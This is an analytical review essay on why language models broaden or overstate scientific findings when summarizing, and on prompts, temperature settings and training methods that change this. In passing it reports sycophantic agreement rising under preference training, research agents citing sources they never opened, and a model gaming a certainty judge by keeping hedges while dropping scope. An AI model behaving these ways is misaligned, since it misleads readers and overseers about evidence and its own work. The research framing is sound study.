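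The models date from 2023 or earlier, and nobody appears to have repeated the hedge count across the training stages of newer ones. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, made a newer comparison using a different measure of confidence. They asked five pretrained models and their finished versions 22,267 factual questions, and calculated the average probability that each model gave to the tokens in its own answer:

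$$\bar{p} = (p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_T)^{1/T}$$

Here T is the number of tokens in the answer, and each p is the probability of one token, given the question and the tokens before it. If an answer had three tokens with probabilities of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.92, the average would be about 0.953. Huang and colleagues counted a wrong answer as a high-confidence error if its average was at least 0.95.

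| Model | Errors before later training | Errors after | Times as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 97 | 1,366 | 14.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 50 | 1,768 | 35.4 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 38 | 596 | 15.7 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 56 | 560 | 10.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | 104 | 2,061 | 19.8 |

Part of the increase came from the usual chatbot prompt format, but training had also changed the models themselves. When the researchers gave three finished models the same plain prompts as the pretrained ones, the finished models still made 4.1 to 13.7 times as many high-confidence errors.

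Huang and colleagues also followed a LLaMA 3.1 8B model through each stage of training. Fine-tuning on example answers concentrated probability on fewer tokens, and preference training then widened the gap between the favored token and the alternatives. By this measure, both stages contribute to the problem.

But a model can give the word "may" a probability of 99%, so a high token probability doesn't mean the wording is confident. If training had taught the model to hedge every medical claim, making its output more predictable would make the hedges more predictable too. These results therefore show that training after pretraining makes models more confident in wrong answers, but not that it removes qualifications from their summaries.

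### From less caution to broader conclusions

Peters and Chin-Yee reason that human raters may favor answers that are "confident and broadly applicable" and give lower ratings to hedged answers or precise but complex ones. A model could then learn to overgeneralize because broad statements seem helpful to the largest number of users. To support this, they cite studies in which RLHF made models express unwarranted confidence or hedge less. Those studies are about certainty, so they don't show whether the same training changes the scope of a claim.

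They argue that if the explanation were right, models still in development should overgeneralize less than finished ones. They count ChatGPT-4.5 as still in development because OpenAI had released it only as a "Research Preview". Its net count on the medical abstracts was 21, compared with 45 for ChatGPT-4o.

This is weak evidence. The preview label describes how OpenAI released the model, not how much preference training it had received, and a company can finish that training before it releases a preview. Two models that weren't previews, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had net counts of 11 and 20, both lower than ChatGPT-4.5's. The study also included only one preview, so any other difference between ChatGPT-4.5 and ChatGPT-4o could explain the result equally well.

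The low rates of some finished models also count against a simple version of the argument. GPT-3.5 Turbo had a net count of 14 and Claude 2 had −1, although both had undergone preference training. Meta used it on both LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.3, but LLaMA 3.3 had more than twice the net count. So preference training doesn't always produce a high rate, and its presence alone can't explain why the rates differ so much.

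The effect of preference training may depend on what each developer's ratings reward. Anthropic's ratings may have favored careful summaries, for example, while Meta's favored sweeping ones. In that case only some ratings would cause overgeneralization, rather than preference training in general, but outsiders can't check this without seeing the ratings. The low rates also don't rule out a smaller effect. Preference training could have raised Claude 2's rate from an even lower level, and nobody can tell without the versions from before that training.

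A bigger problem for the argument is that many of the summaries Peters and Chin-Yee counted as overgeneralized kept hedges such as "suggests" and "may". If raters' dislike of hedges were causing the overgeneralization, these words should have been among the first the models removed. Pressure against hedging also doesn't predict the results for LLaMA 3.3. It broadened more conclusions than any other model in Peters and Chin-Yee's study, but when Belem and colleagues had it paraphrase scientific findings, it raised their certainty no more often than it lowered it.

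Raters could instead reward broad claims directly, whether or not they contain hedges. A person who wants advice about blood pressure might prefer "The drug may help older adults" to a sentence about 12 weeks and people aged 60 to 75, because the short version seems more relevant to them. This explanation fits the data better, but the evidence about hedges doesn't support it. It would need separate evidence that raters prefer broader claims, which nobody seems to have collected.

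*Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests a way to test this. The researchers identified words that training on human feedback had probably made more common, then showed different versions of the same text to participants, who chose the version with more of those words 52.4% of the time. By the same arithmetic as for the blood pressure summaries, training that reached its optimum could turn even this small preference into roughly sevenfold odds. For texts containing "nuanced", the figure fell to 46.6%, perhaps because participants had grown tired of the word. A similar experiment could offer raters two summaries that differ only in whether they mention the patients' age.

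### Closing phrases in the published examples

Peters and Chin-Yee print nine randomly selected overgeneralized sentences. Eight of them open with a phrase that introduces a finding or conclusion, such as "The key takeaway is that", "Overall, the study suggests that" or "The study concluded that". This seems to support the idea that the effect is strongest in closing summaries.

But the coders did not record where each sentence appeared. They looked for claims about results, and "The findings suggest" is an ordinary way to introduce one anywhere in a summary. Most of the original sentences also appear to be conclusions, which usually come last in an abstract, so a model that follows the abstract's order will put its version last too. A broadened conclusion would then appear at the end of the summary even if position had no effect.

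Models can overstate a finding without writing a closing summary. In Belem and colleagues' main experiment, models stated findings more firmly when they reworded single sentences. The effect could still be stronger in closing summaries, but nobody has measured the difference.

### Habits from human writing

Scientists and journalists overgeneralized before chatbots existed. Peters and Chin-Yee cite DeJesus and colleagues (2019) on generic language in scientific communication, and Sumner and colleagues (2016) on exaggerations and missing caveats in press releases and health news. *Generalization bias in science* (Peters, Krauss and Braganza, 2022) argues that scientists often generalize automatically, without first considering whether their sample supports the generalization.

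A model could learn to overgeneralize in pretraining, when it learns to predict scientific writing that contains generalized conclusions. In Peters and Chin-Yee's 2025 study, 88 of the 100 abstracts from the wider science journals contained one. They raise the possibility that models absorbed this bias from their training text, as they do gender or racial biases.

This explanation has the advantage of needing no assumptions about raters, but it does not easily account for the differences between models. All the developers train on large amounts of human writing, yet Claude 2 made medical conclusions no broader overall, while LLaMA 3.3 broadened most of those that could be broadened. Either the training texts differed more than one would expect, or later training strengthened the tendency to overgeneralize in some models and suppressed it in others.

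Human writing also contains careful summaries, such as those in *NEJM Journal Watch*, which weren't significantly broader than the articles they summarized. A pretrained model is trained on both kinds. Preference training could make a model more likely to use the style of a press release than that of a medical digest, even if it doesn't create the habit of overgeneralizing. In that case, pretraining data and preference training would each partly explain the overgeneralization.

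### Compression and simplification

A summary has to be shorter than its source, and limits such as "through 26 weeks" are easy to cut. This would explain much of the overgeneralization in the dulaglutide sentence, which left out the dose, the schedule and the length of the trial. In Belem and colleagues' experiments, shorter outputs also tended to sound more certain.

But many of the changes that Peters and Chin-Yee counted don't shorten a summary. Replacing "was" with "is" leaves the word count the same, and adding a recommendation increases it, as did adding "safe" to the dulaglutide sentence. Compression can explain missing limits better than it explains changes of tense or new advice.

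Models may also broaden a claim when they simplify its wording. The diabetes paper referred to each additional "optimal modifiable factor", which ChatGPT-4o changed to "every additional healthy lifestyle choice". The second phrase is much clearer but looser, because a reader may count choices that the researchers never studied. Peters and Chin-Yee didn't tell the models who would read the summaries, so a model could reasonably have written for the public. Belem and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since models inflated certainty more often in a news style than in plain paraphrases.

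Preference training could cause overgeneralization by teaching models to simplify, so simplification is not an entirely separate explanation. Raters without medical training may prefer "healthy lifestyle choice" because they understand it, and a model trained on their ratings could learn to overgeneralize even though no rater wanted a broader or more decisive conclusion. The same is true of compression if raters prefer short summaries.

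### Forgetting

Peters and Chin-Yee's other suggestion is catastrophic forgetting, in which training a model on something new damages what it learned before. A model might report the scope of findings accurately after pretraining, then lose some of that skill when its developer trains it to chat.

Huang and colleagues' results offer some indirect support. In all five families, the finished model's accuracy on the factual questions was about 8 to 11 percentage points lower than the pretrained model's. However, they checked the answers by matching text, so differences in phrasing or formatting could account for some of the drop.

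Forgetting alone would probably lead a model to broaden conclusions about as often as it narrows them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet roughly did this, but LLaMA 3.3 broadened 89% and narrowed 10%. A model that could no longer track a study's limits might fall back on the generic style of its pretraining text, but then the human writing in that text would explain the direction of the errors.

### Comparing checkpoints of one model

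The main weakness of the evidence so far is that it compares finished models from different companies, which differ in almost everything. Comparing checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) from before and after preference training would avoid this problem.

Existing models can be used to test whether preference training causes the overgeneralization. According to *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), the developers of OLMo 3 7B, OLMo 3.1 32B and Tülu 3 8B have published checkpoints after pretraining, fine-tuning, preference training and a final stage of reinforcement learning. The paper used these checkpoints to study how models respond to a user's opinions. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the effect of a stated opinion on the model's agreement rose from 19 to 42 during preference training. Comparing checkpoints can therefore reveal a large change in behavior at a particular stage.

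A test for overgeneralization would have each checkpoint summarize the same 100 medical abstracts from the 2025 study, with the same temperature and length limit. Pretrained models don't reliably follow instructions, so every prompt would include the same few abstracts with sample summaries before the new abstract. Those samples could make the model's summaries more careful or more sweeping, so the researchers should repeat the test with different sets. They would also give the finished model an ordinary request without samples, to check that its summaries in the test resemble the ones users see.

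Coders who didn't know which checkpoint had written each summary would then apply the 2025 rules and count missing limits and lost hedges. Suppose the fine-tuned checkpoint broadened 24 of the 80 restricted abstracts and the preference-trained one broadened 40, with 20 new cases and 4 reversals. McNemar's test would give a p-value of about .002. A rise from 24 to 28, with 10 new cases and 6 reversals, would give about .45, so detecting a small effect would take many more abstracts.

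The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Across checkpoints | Within a summary |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings that favor decisive endings | rises mainly at preference training | strongest in the last sentence |
| Ratings that favor broad claims anywhere | rises mainly at preference training | no special role for the last sentence |
| Habits from human writing | already high after pretraining | follows human writers' habits, so often strong at the end |
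| Compression | rises only where summaries get shorter | strongest where a sentence condenses the most text |
| Simplification for lay readers | rises where the wording gets simpler, and falls if the prompt specifies expert readers | strongest where the model replaces technical terms |
| Forgetting | rises at any later stage, along with errors in the other direction | no clear pattern |

A rise at fine-tuning would point instead to the example answers, which in Tülu 3's case were mostly machine-written.

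A rise in overgeneralization at preference training would still not prove that human raters wanted decisive summaries, because the preferences can come from models. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the preference data for OLMo 3. In 125,000 pairs, a large Qwen model wrote every preferred answer and a much smaller one wrote every rejected answer. A GPT model judged another 125,000 pairs. Preference training more than doubled OLMo 3 7B's rate of sycophantic agreement with users, and the Qwen pairs raised it more than the GPT-judged pairs did.

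A model trained on the Qwen pairs could learn to overgeneralize because the large model did so more often than the small one. To test the role of human raters, researchers would have to train one copy of the fine-tuned checkpoint on human comparisons and a second copy on the same comparisons without the pairs in which the preferred answer made the broader claim. If only the first copy began to overgeneralize more often, the human ratings would be the likely cause.

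The results might not apply to the newest commercial models either. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, the open models behaved like older chatbots, while a user's phrasing had less effect on recent frontier models. The researchers think the frontier models' developers may have added a training step that the open models lack.

### Coding the 2025 summaries by position

The premise about closing summaries would take less work to test, because Peters and Chin-Yee have published both the summaries and the generalized conclusions that their coders identified. Another team could check whether each of these conclusions comes from the last sentence of its summary. The six newer models alone wrote 1,120 summaries of medical abstracts whose conclusions were restricted.

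The team would have to compare rates, not just counts. Suppose the last sentences of 100 summaries contained 90 claims about results, 36 of them broadened, while the earlier sentences contained 200 such claims, 40 of them broadened. The counts of 36 and 40 are similar, but the rates are 40% and 20%. The published lists of generalized conclusions don't include the claims that stayed within the study's limits, so coders would have to mark those too to calculate the rates.

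The team should also match each claim with its source sentence in the abstract. If models broadened the abstract's conclusion equally often whether they put it first or last in the summary, the broadening would depend on the type of claim rather than its position. The team would need to decide in advance how to treat summaries that consist of bullet points or a single sentence.

Even a strong effect of position could come from habits in human writing, since people also like to end on a broad claim. Coding the checkpoints' summaries in the same way would be the most informative step, because only one explanation in the table, that ratings favor decisive endings, predicts that the gap between the last sentence and the others will widen mainly during preference training.

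## Prompts, settings and training methods that change the outcome

Peters and Chin-Yee tried the simplest remedy, which is to ask the chatbot to be accurate, and most of the models overgeneralized more.

### Asking for accuracy

Peters and Chin-Yee compared three prompts. The first only asked for a summary. The second included the phrase "take a deep breath and work on this problem step by step", which had produced the most accurate answers in an earlier study of prompts. The third told the model "do not introduce any inaccuracies when summarizing". The odds of a generalized conclusion were 1.90 times as high with this accuracy prompt as with the plain request (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). The step-by-step prompt made no significant difference overall.

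Both results are averages over models that reacted very differently. These are the net counts for the 100 medical abstracts:

| Model | Plain request | Step by step | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14 | 17 | 26 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 30 | 30 | 36 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 55 | 60 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 69 | 56 | 73 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 19 | 4 |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 48 | 67 |

Peters and Chin-Yee write that the accuracy prompt raised the net count by up to 15 points in some models, citing ChatGPT-4o, but DeepSeek's count rose by 41. With the accuracy prompt, DeepSeek's odds of a generalized conclusion were about eight times as high as with the plain request, while GPT-4 Turbo's were only 1.3 times as high. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's generalized summaries fell from 31 to 24, but that drop could easily be due to chance. The step-by-step prompt seems to have had no overall effect partly because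 it helped LLaMA 3.3 and hurt DeepSeek.

Some of the increase for the two older models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, isn't error. Across all 200 abstracts, the accuracy prompt raised their combined net count from 47 to 74. Sixteen of the extra 27 were newly broadened conclusions. The other 11 arose because the models less often narrowed a conclusion that was already generalized (6 times instead of 17), which made those summaries more faithful. Less frequent narrowing explains little of DeepSeek's increase, since 38 of its extra 41 were newly broadened conclusions.

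Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the prompt backfired through something like "ironic rebound", a psychological effect in which people who try not to think of something, such as a pink elephant, think of it more. Mentioning inaccuracies might likewise make a model more likely to produce them. Peters and Chin-Yee did not test this explanation, and they warn against treating models as if they had human minds.

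The explanation is not very convincing. A pink elephant is a specific thing to think of, but nothing in the word "inaccuracies" suggests the present tense. A rebound should also have affected the instruction "Do not hallucinate", but Belem and colleagues tested it and found no sign that it backfired. A model told to avoid inaccuracies may instead include more of the abstract's claims. One generalized claim makes the whole summary count as generalized, so a fuller summary has more chances to be counted. That would also explain why the older models narrowed fewer conclusions.

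Comparing the lengths of the published summaries would show whether the accuracy prompt produced longer ones. Testing for a rebound would require new summaries, generated with a prompt that phrases the same request positively, such as "report each result as the abstract reports it". If that prompt increased overgeneralization just as much, the mention of inaccuracies would not be the cause.

### Asking a model to keep the certainty

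Belem and colleagues tried more specific instructions. They added three sentences, one at a time, to their prompts for paraphrases and news-style versions of scientific findings:

1. "Preserve semantics of the original text."
2. "Do not hallucinate."
3. "Preserve the degree of certainty in the original text."

With all three sentences in place, the average share of outputs whose certainty changed fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news style. The first two sentences reduced rises and falls in certainty by about the same proportion, so rises remained more common. The third made rises and falls almost equally common.

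But roughly one paraphrase in five was still firmer than the original, and about as many were more tentative. These differences would balance out for a researcher who averages over hundreds of summaries, but not for a patient who reads only one.

The judge had also compared the scientific findings with real news reports of them, and found a change in certainty in 23.9% of cases. The models' rate was still much higher with all three instructions, at 41.9%. The comparison is rough because the journalists had other information and goals.

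The prompt for paraphrases may have limited the improvement. It included the instruction to "avoid copying phrases from the provided text", and the easiest way to preserve a "may" is to copy it. Belem and colleagues did not test the prompt without this instruction.

An instruction to preserve certainty probably works better than a ban on inaccuracies because it names what the model should keep. Neither study tested a similar instruction for scope, which would tell the model to state who took part, what the researchers compared and how long the study lasted. The dulaglutide sentence lost these details. Including them would make the summary longer.

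### The conflict over temperature

Peters and Chin-Yee recommend a temperature of 0 for important summaries. In their regression, the odds of a generalized conclusion were 76% lower at 0 than at 0.7. But Belem and colleagues found that greedy decoding, which amounts to a temperature of 0, made certainty distortion worse, so the two studies seem to support opposite settings.

The 2025 result rests on 400 summaries at temperature 0. These summaries probably came from the older models, because LLaMA 3.3 was the only newer model that Peters and Chin-Yee used through an API, and they list its temperature as 0.7. The effect is also surprisingly large. At 0.7, 70.5% of GPT-4 Turbo's summaries were generalized. Cutting those odds by 76% would give about 36%, far below the 54% of original abstracts that were generalized, so the model would have gone from broadening conclusions to narrowing them. This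 may be partly because the regression adjusts for differences among abstracts, which tends to make odds ratios more extreme. The paper's tables don't include counts for temperature 0, so a reader would have to work them out from the published data.

Belem and colleagues normally ran their models at a temperature of 1, sampling only from the likeliest tokens that together made up 90% of the probability. When they switched to greedy decoding, distortion of scientific findings rose by 9% to 20%, depending on the model, with the largest increase for Llama 3.3 70B. Most of the added distortions made the finding sound more certain.

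Both results could be right, because a low temperature doesn't favor careful wording. It favors whatever wording the model already finds likeliest. If a model gives candidate i a probability of p_i at a temperature of 1, its probability at temperature T is

$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Setting the temperature to 0 prevents an overgeneralized verb only if another verb is more likely. Suppose a model has two candidates, "lowered" with a probability of 60% and the overgeneralized "lowers" with 40%. The chance of "lowers" is about 36% at a temperature of 0.7 and zero at a temperature of 0. If the probabilities are reversed, the chance of "lowers" is about 64% at 0.7 and 100% at 0.

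The tasks could easily have produced this difference. A model that summarizes an abstract may reuse its sentences, so the most likely verb is often the one in the abstract. A model that has to avoid the source's phrases must reword them, and the most likely rewording may be a firmer stock phrase. The models and measures also differed. "The drug clearly lowered blood pressure" would count as restricted in the 2025 study because it is in the past tense, but Belem's judge would probably count it as more certain than the same sentence without "clearly".

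To decide between these explanations, researchers would have to vary one thing at a time. They could run the same models at temperatures of 0, 0.7 and 1, have each model summarize abstracts and reword single sentences, and score every output with both instruments. Llama 3.3 70B would be a good first choice, since both teams used it. The task would explain the conflicting results if a low temperature helped with summaries but hurt with rewording under the same instrument, while the choice of instrument would explain them if the effect of temperature changed with the instrument.

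In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models simulated forecasts, for example of a flood or a cancer diagnosis, each consisting of 100 sampled probabilities. The models had to describe each forecast with a phrase from a fixed list, which ran from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". Raising the temperature from 0 towards 0.9 slightly improved how well the order of the chosen phrases matched the order of the probabilities, but made the models considerably less consistent when the researchers repeated a request.

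Choosing from a list is much simpler than summarizing a paper, but the result still shows that a repeatable answer can be wrong. At temperature 0, a model will tend to repeat an overgeneralized sentence, so a user can't detect the error by asking twice. Many chat websites don't let users change the temperature.

### A hidden instruction to use the past tense

Peters and Chin-Yee also propose shadow prompting, in which developers add a hidden instruction to each request. The instruction would tell the chatbot to report scientific results in the past tense, as top medical journals usually do. Peters and Chin-Yee did not test this proposal.

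Requiring the past tense would almost certainly improve a model's score when summaries are coded for overgeneralization, but a past-tense summary can still mislead by leaving out a study's limits. Lay readers in Clelland and Haigh's experiment barely distinguished "helped" from "helps", so the rule might do little to protect the readers who most need it.

The rule could also introduce errors, because most of the abstracts from the wider science journals contained a generalized conclusion. If the original conclusion is that a protein binds to a receptor, a summary stating that it "bound" to the receptor makes a general claim about biology sound like an event in one laboratory. Readers wouldn't know why the summary was worded that way, because the instruction is hidden from them.

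### Choosing a model by its record

Peters and Chin-Yee based their advice to use Claude or older models on measurements, but it is now outdated because those models are no longer available and newer rankings vary by task.

The prompt can change how models rank. With the plain request, DeepSeek's net count was 19 below ChatGPT-4o's, but with the accuracy prompt it was 7 above. A model's test results therefore apply only to requests much like those tested.

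To keep such records up to date with the 2025 coding, people or a model judge validated against human readers would have to read every summary. Developers who optimized for the score would also have a reason to adopt the past-tense rule.

### Making research agents read their sources

The best-tested remedy applies to research agents, which often cite pages they haven't opened. Singha Roy and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 write new reports on 61 of the ResearcherBench questions. In some conditions, the models searched the web as before. In others, they had no web search but received the full text of every document that their original report had cited. The researchers also ran each version with and without instructions to match the strength of each claim to its evidence. The table gives the percentage of materially smoothed claims:

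| | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29 | 61 |
| Web search and instructions | 26 | 44 |
| Full documents | 23 | 51 |
| Full documents and instructions | 12 | 25 |

The combination removed more than half of the smoothing in both models, which was more than the two separate effects added together. This makes sense because a model can't report a limitation it hasn't read, and may leave out one it has read unless the user asks. This may also help explain why chatbots given full medical articles but only a plain request still broadened the conclusions in 2025.

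One claim in the study was about how a model can learn new tasks without losing what it learned before. Luna or Sonnet originally wrote that protection for important parts of the model "should be soft and probabilistic, not permanently frozen". The judge gave this a 4 because the evidence showed that freezing parts of a model also works. The version written with the documents and instructions listed freezing among several options and got a 1. This version is more faithful to the evidence, but an engineer can no longer tell from it which method to choose.

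The reports written from full documents were 1.2 to 1.6 times as long as the originals. They contained slightly fewer main claims, so the improvement didn't come from adding safe claims. Working from full documents also requires a lot of reading, since the cited documents for one report came to about 117,000 tokens for Luna and 324,000 for Sonnet 5.

Two features of the experiment probably make the result look better than it is. The models received exactly the documents that the judge's evidence came from, whereas an agent in ordinary use would have to find them and decide what to read. The score also measures only overstatement, so a needlessly weak claim can get a 1. Telling a model to be careful could make it add unnecessary caveats like those GPT-6 Astra added to research papers, and this test wouldn't detect them.

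### Training models to hedge

A prompt has to work against whatever habits a model already has. Training could change the habits themselves. Eikema and colleagues propose one method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025). It builds a set of training examples from the model's own answers:

1. The model answers a question.
2. The procedure estimates how confident the model is in that answer.
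3. A table converts the estimate into words. For example, a confidence of 0.1 or less becomes "impossible".
4. The procedure adds a short sentence such as "It is impossible" after the answer, or a second model works the hedge into the answer itself.

Fine-tuning on many such examples teaches the model to choose hedges that match its confidence, without changing which answers it tends to give. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues cite this work as improving the calibration of hedges.

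Making a model's wording faithful to its own uncertainty is the wrong goal for research summaries, which have to convey the researchers' uncertainty. A model trained on extensive material about statins could be very confident that they work and drop the "may" from a small trial's conclusion. With an unfamiliar drug, it could add a doubt that the researchers never expressed. Belem and colleagues found no meaningful link between a model's belief in a claim and how it changed the claim's certainty, which is another reason to doubt that better-calibrated beliefs would fix the problem.

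*Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024), by Yona, Aharoni and Geva, cites research that contrasts "I am uncertain", which expresses a speaker's own doubt, with "It is uncertain", which expresses doubt that lies in the data. A good summary might need both kinds of wording, such as "The authors write that the drug may help" for doubt in the data and "I'm not sure I have read their table correctly" for the model's own doubt.

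Belem and colleagues suggest methods that would compare each output with its source, but they did not test them. The simplest is reranking, in which a model writes several versions and a judge rejects those that change the source's level of certainty. If each version had an independent 40% chance of such a change, the chance that all four versions in a set had one would be 0.4⁴, or about 2.6%. In practice, versions by the same model tend to share mistakes, and the judge makes mistakes too. Reranking also requires the versions to differ, so it can't be combined with a temperature of 0, and it multiplies the computation needed for every summary.

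Developers could instead do the extra work once, during training, by fine-tuning a model on rewrites that preserve certainty or by using preference training in which any shift in certainty lowers the score. Leng and colleagues showed with their corrected reward model that such training can work, at least for numerical confidence scores. Yona and colleagues mention another proposal, a "conservative" reward model that penalizes incorrect facts. This might stop a chatbot from inventing a 27% improvement in memory, but it would probably miss an overgeneralization such as "The drug lowers blood pressure in older adults", which may well be true.

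Any such reward would have to cover scope as well as certainty. A model trained only to score well with Belem's judge could learn to write sentences like "The drug may help patients", which keeps the invented trial's "may" but drops the age range, the diagnosis and the time limit. The reward would also have to penalize understatement as well as overstatement, or the model could raise its score by hedging everything.
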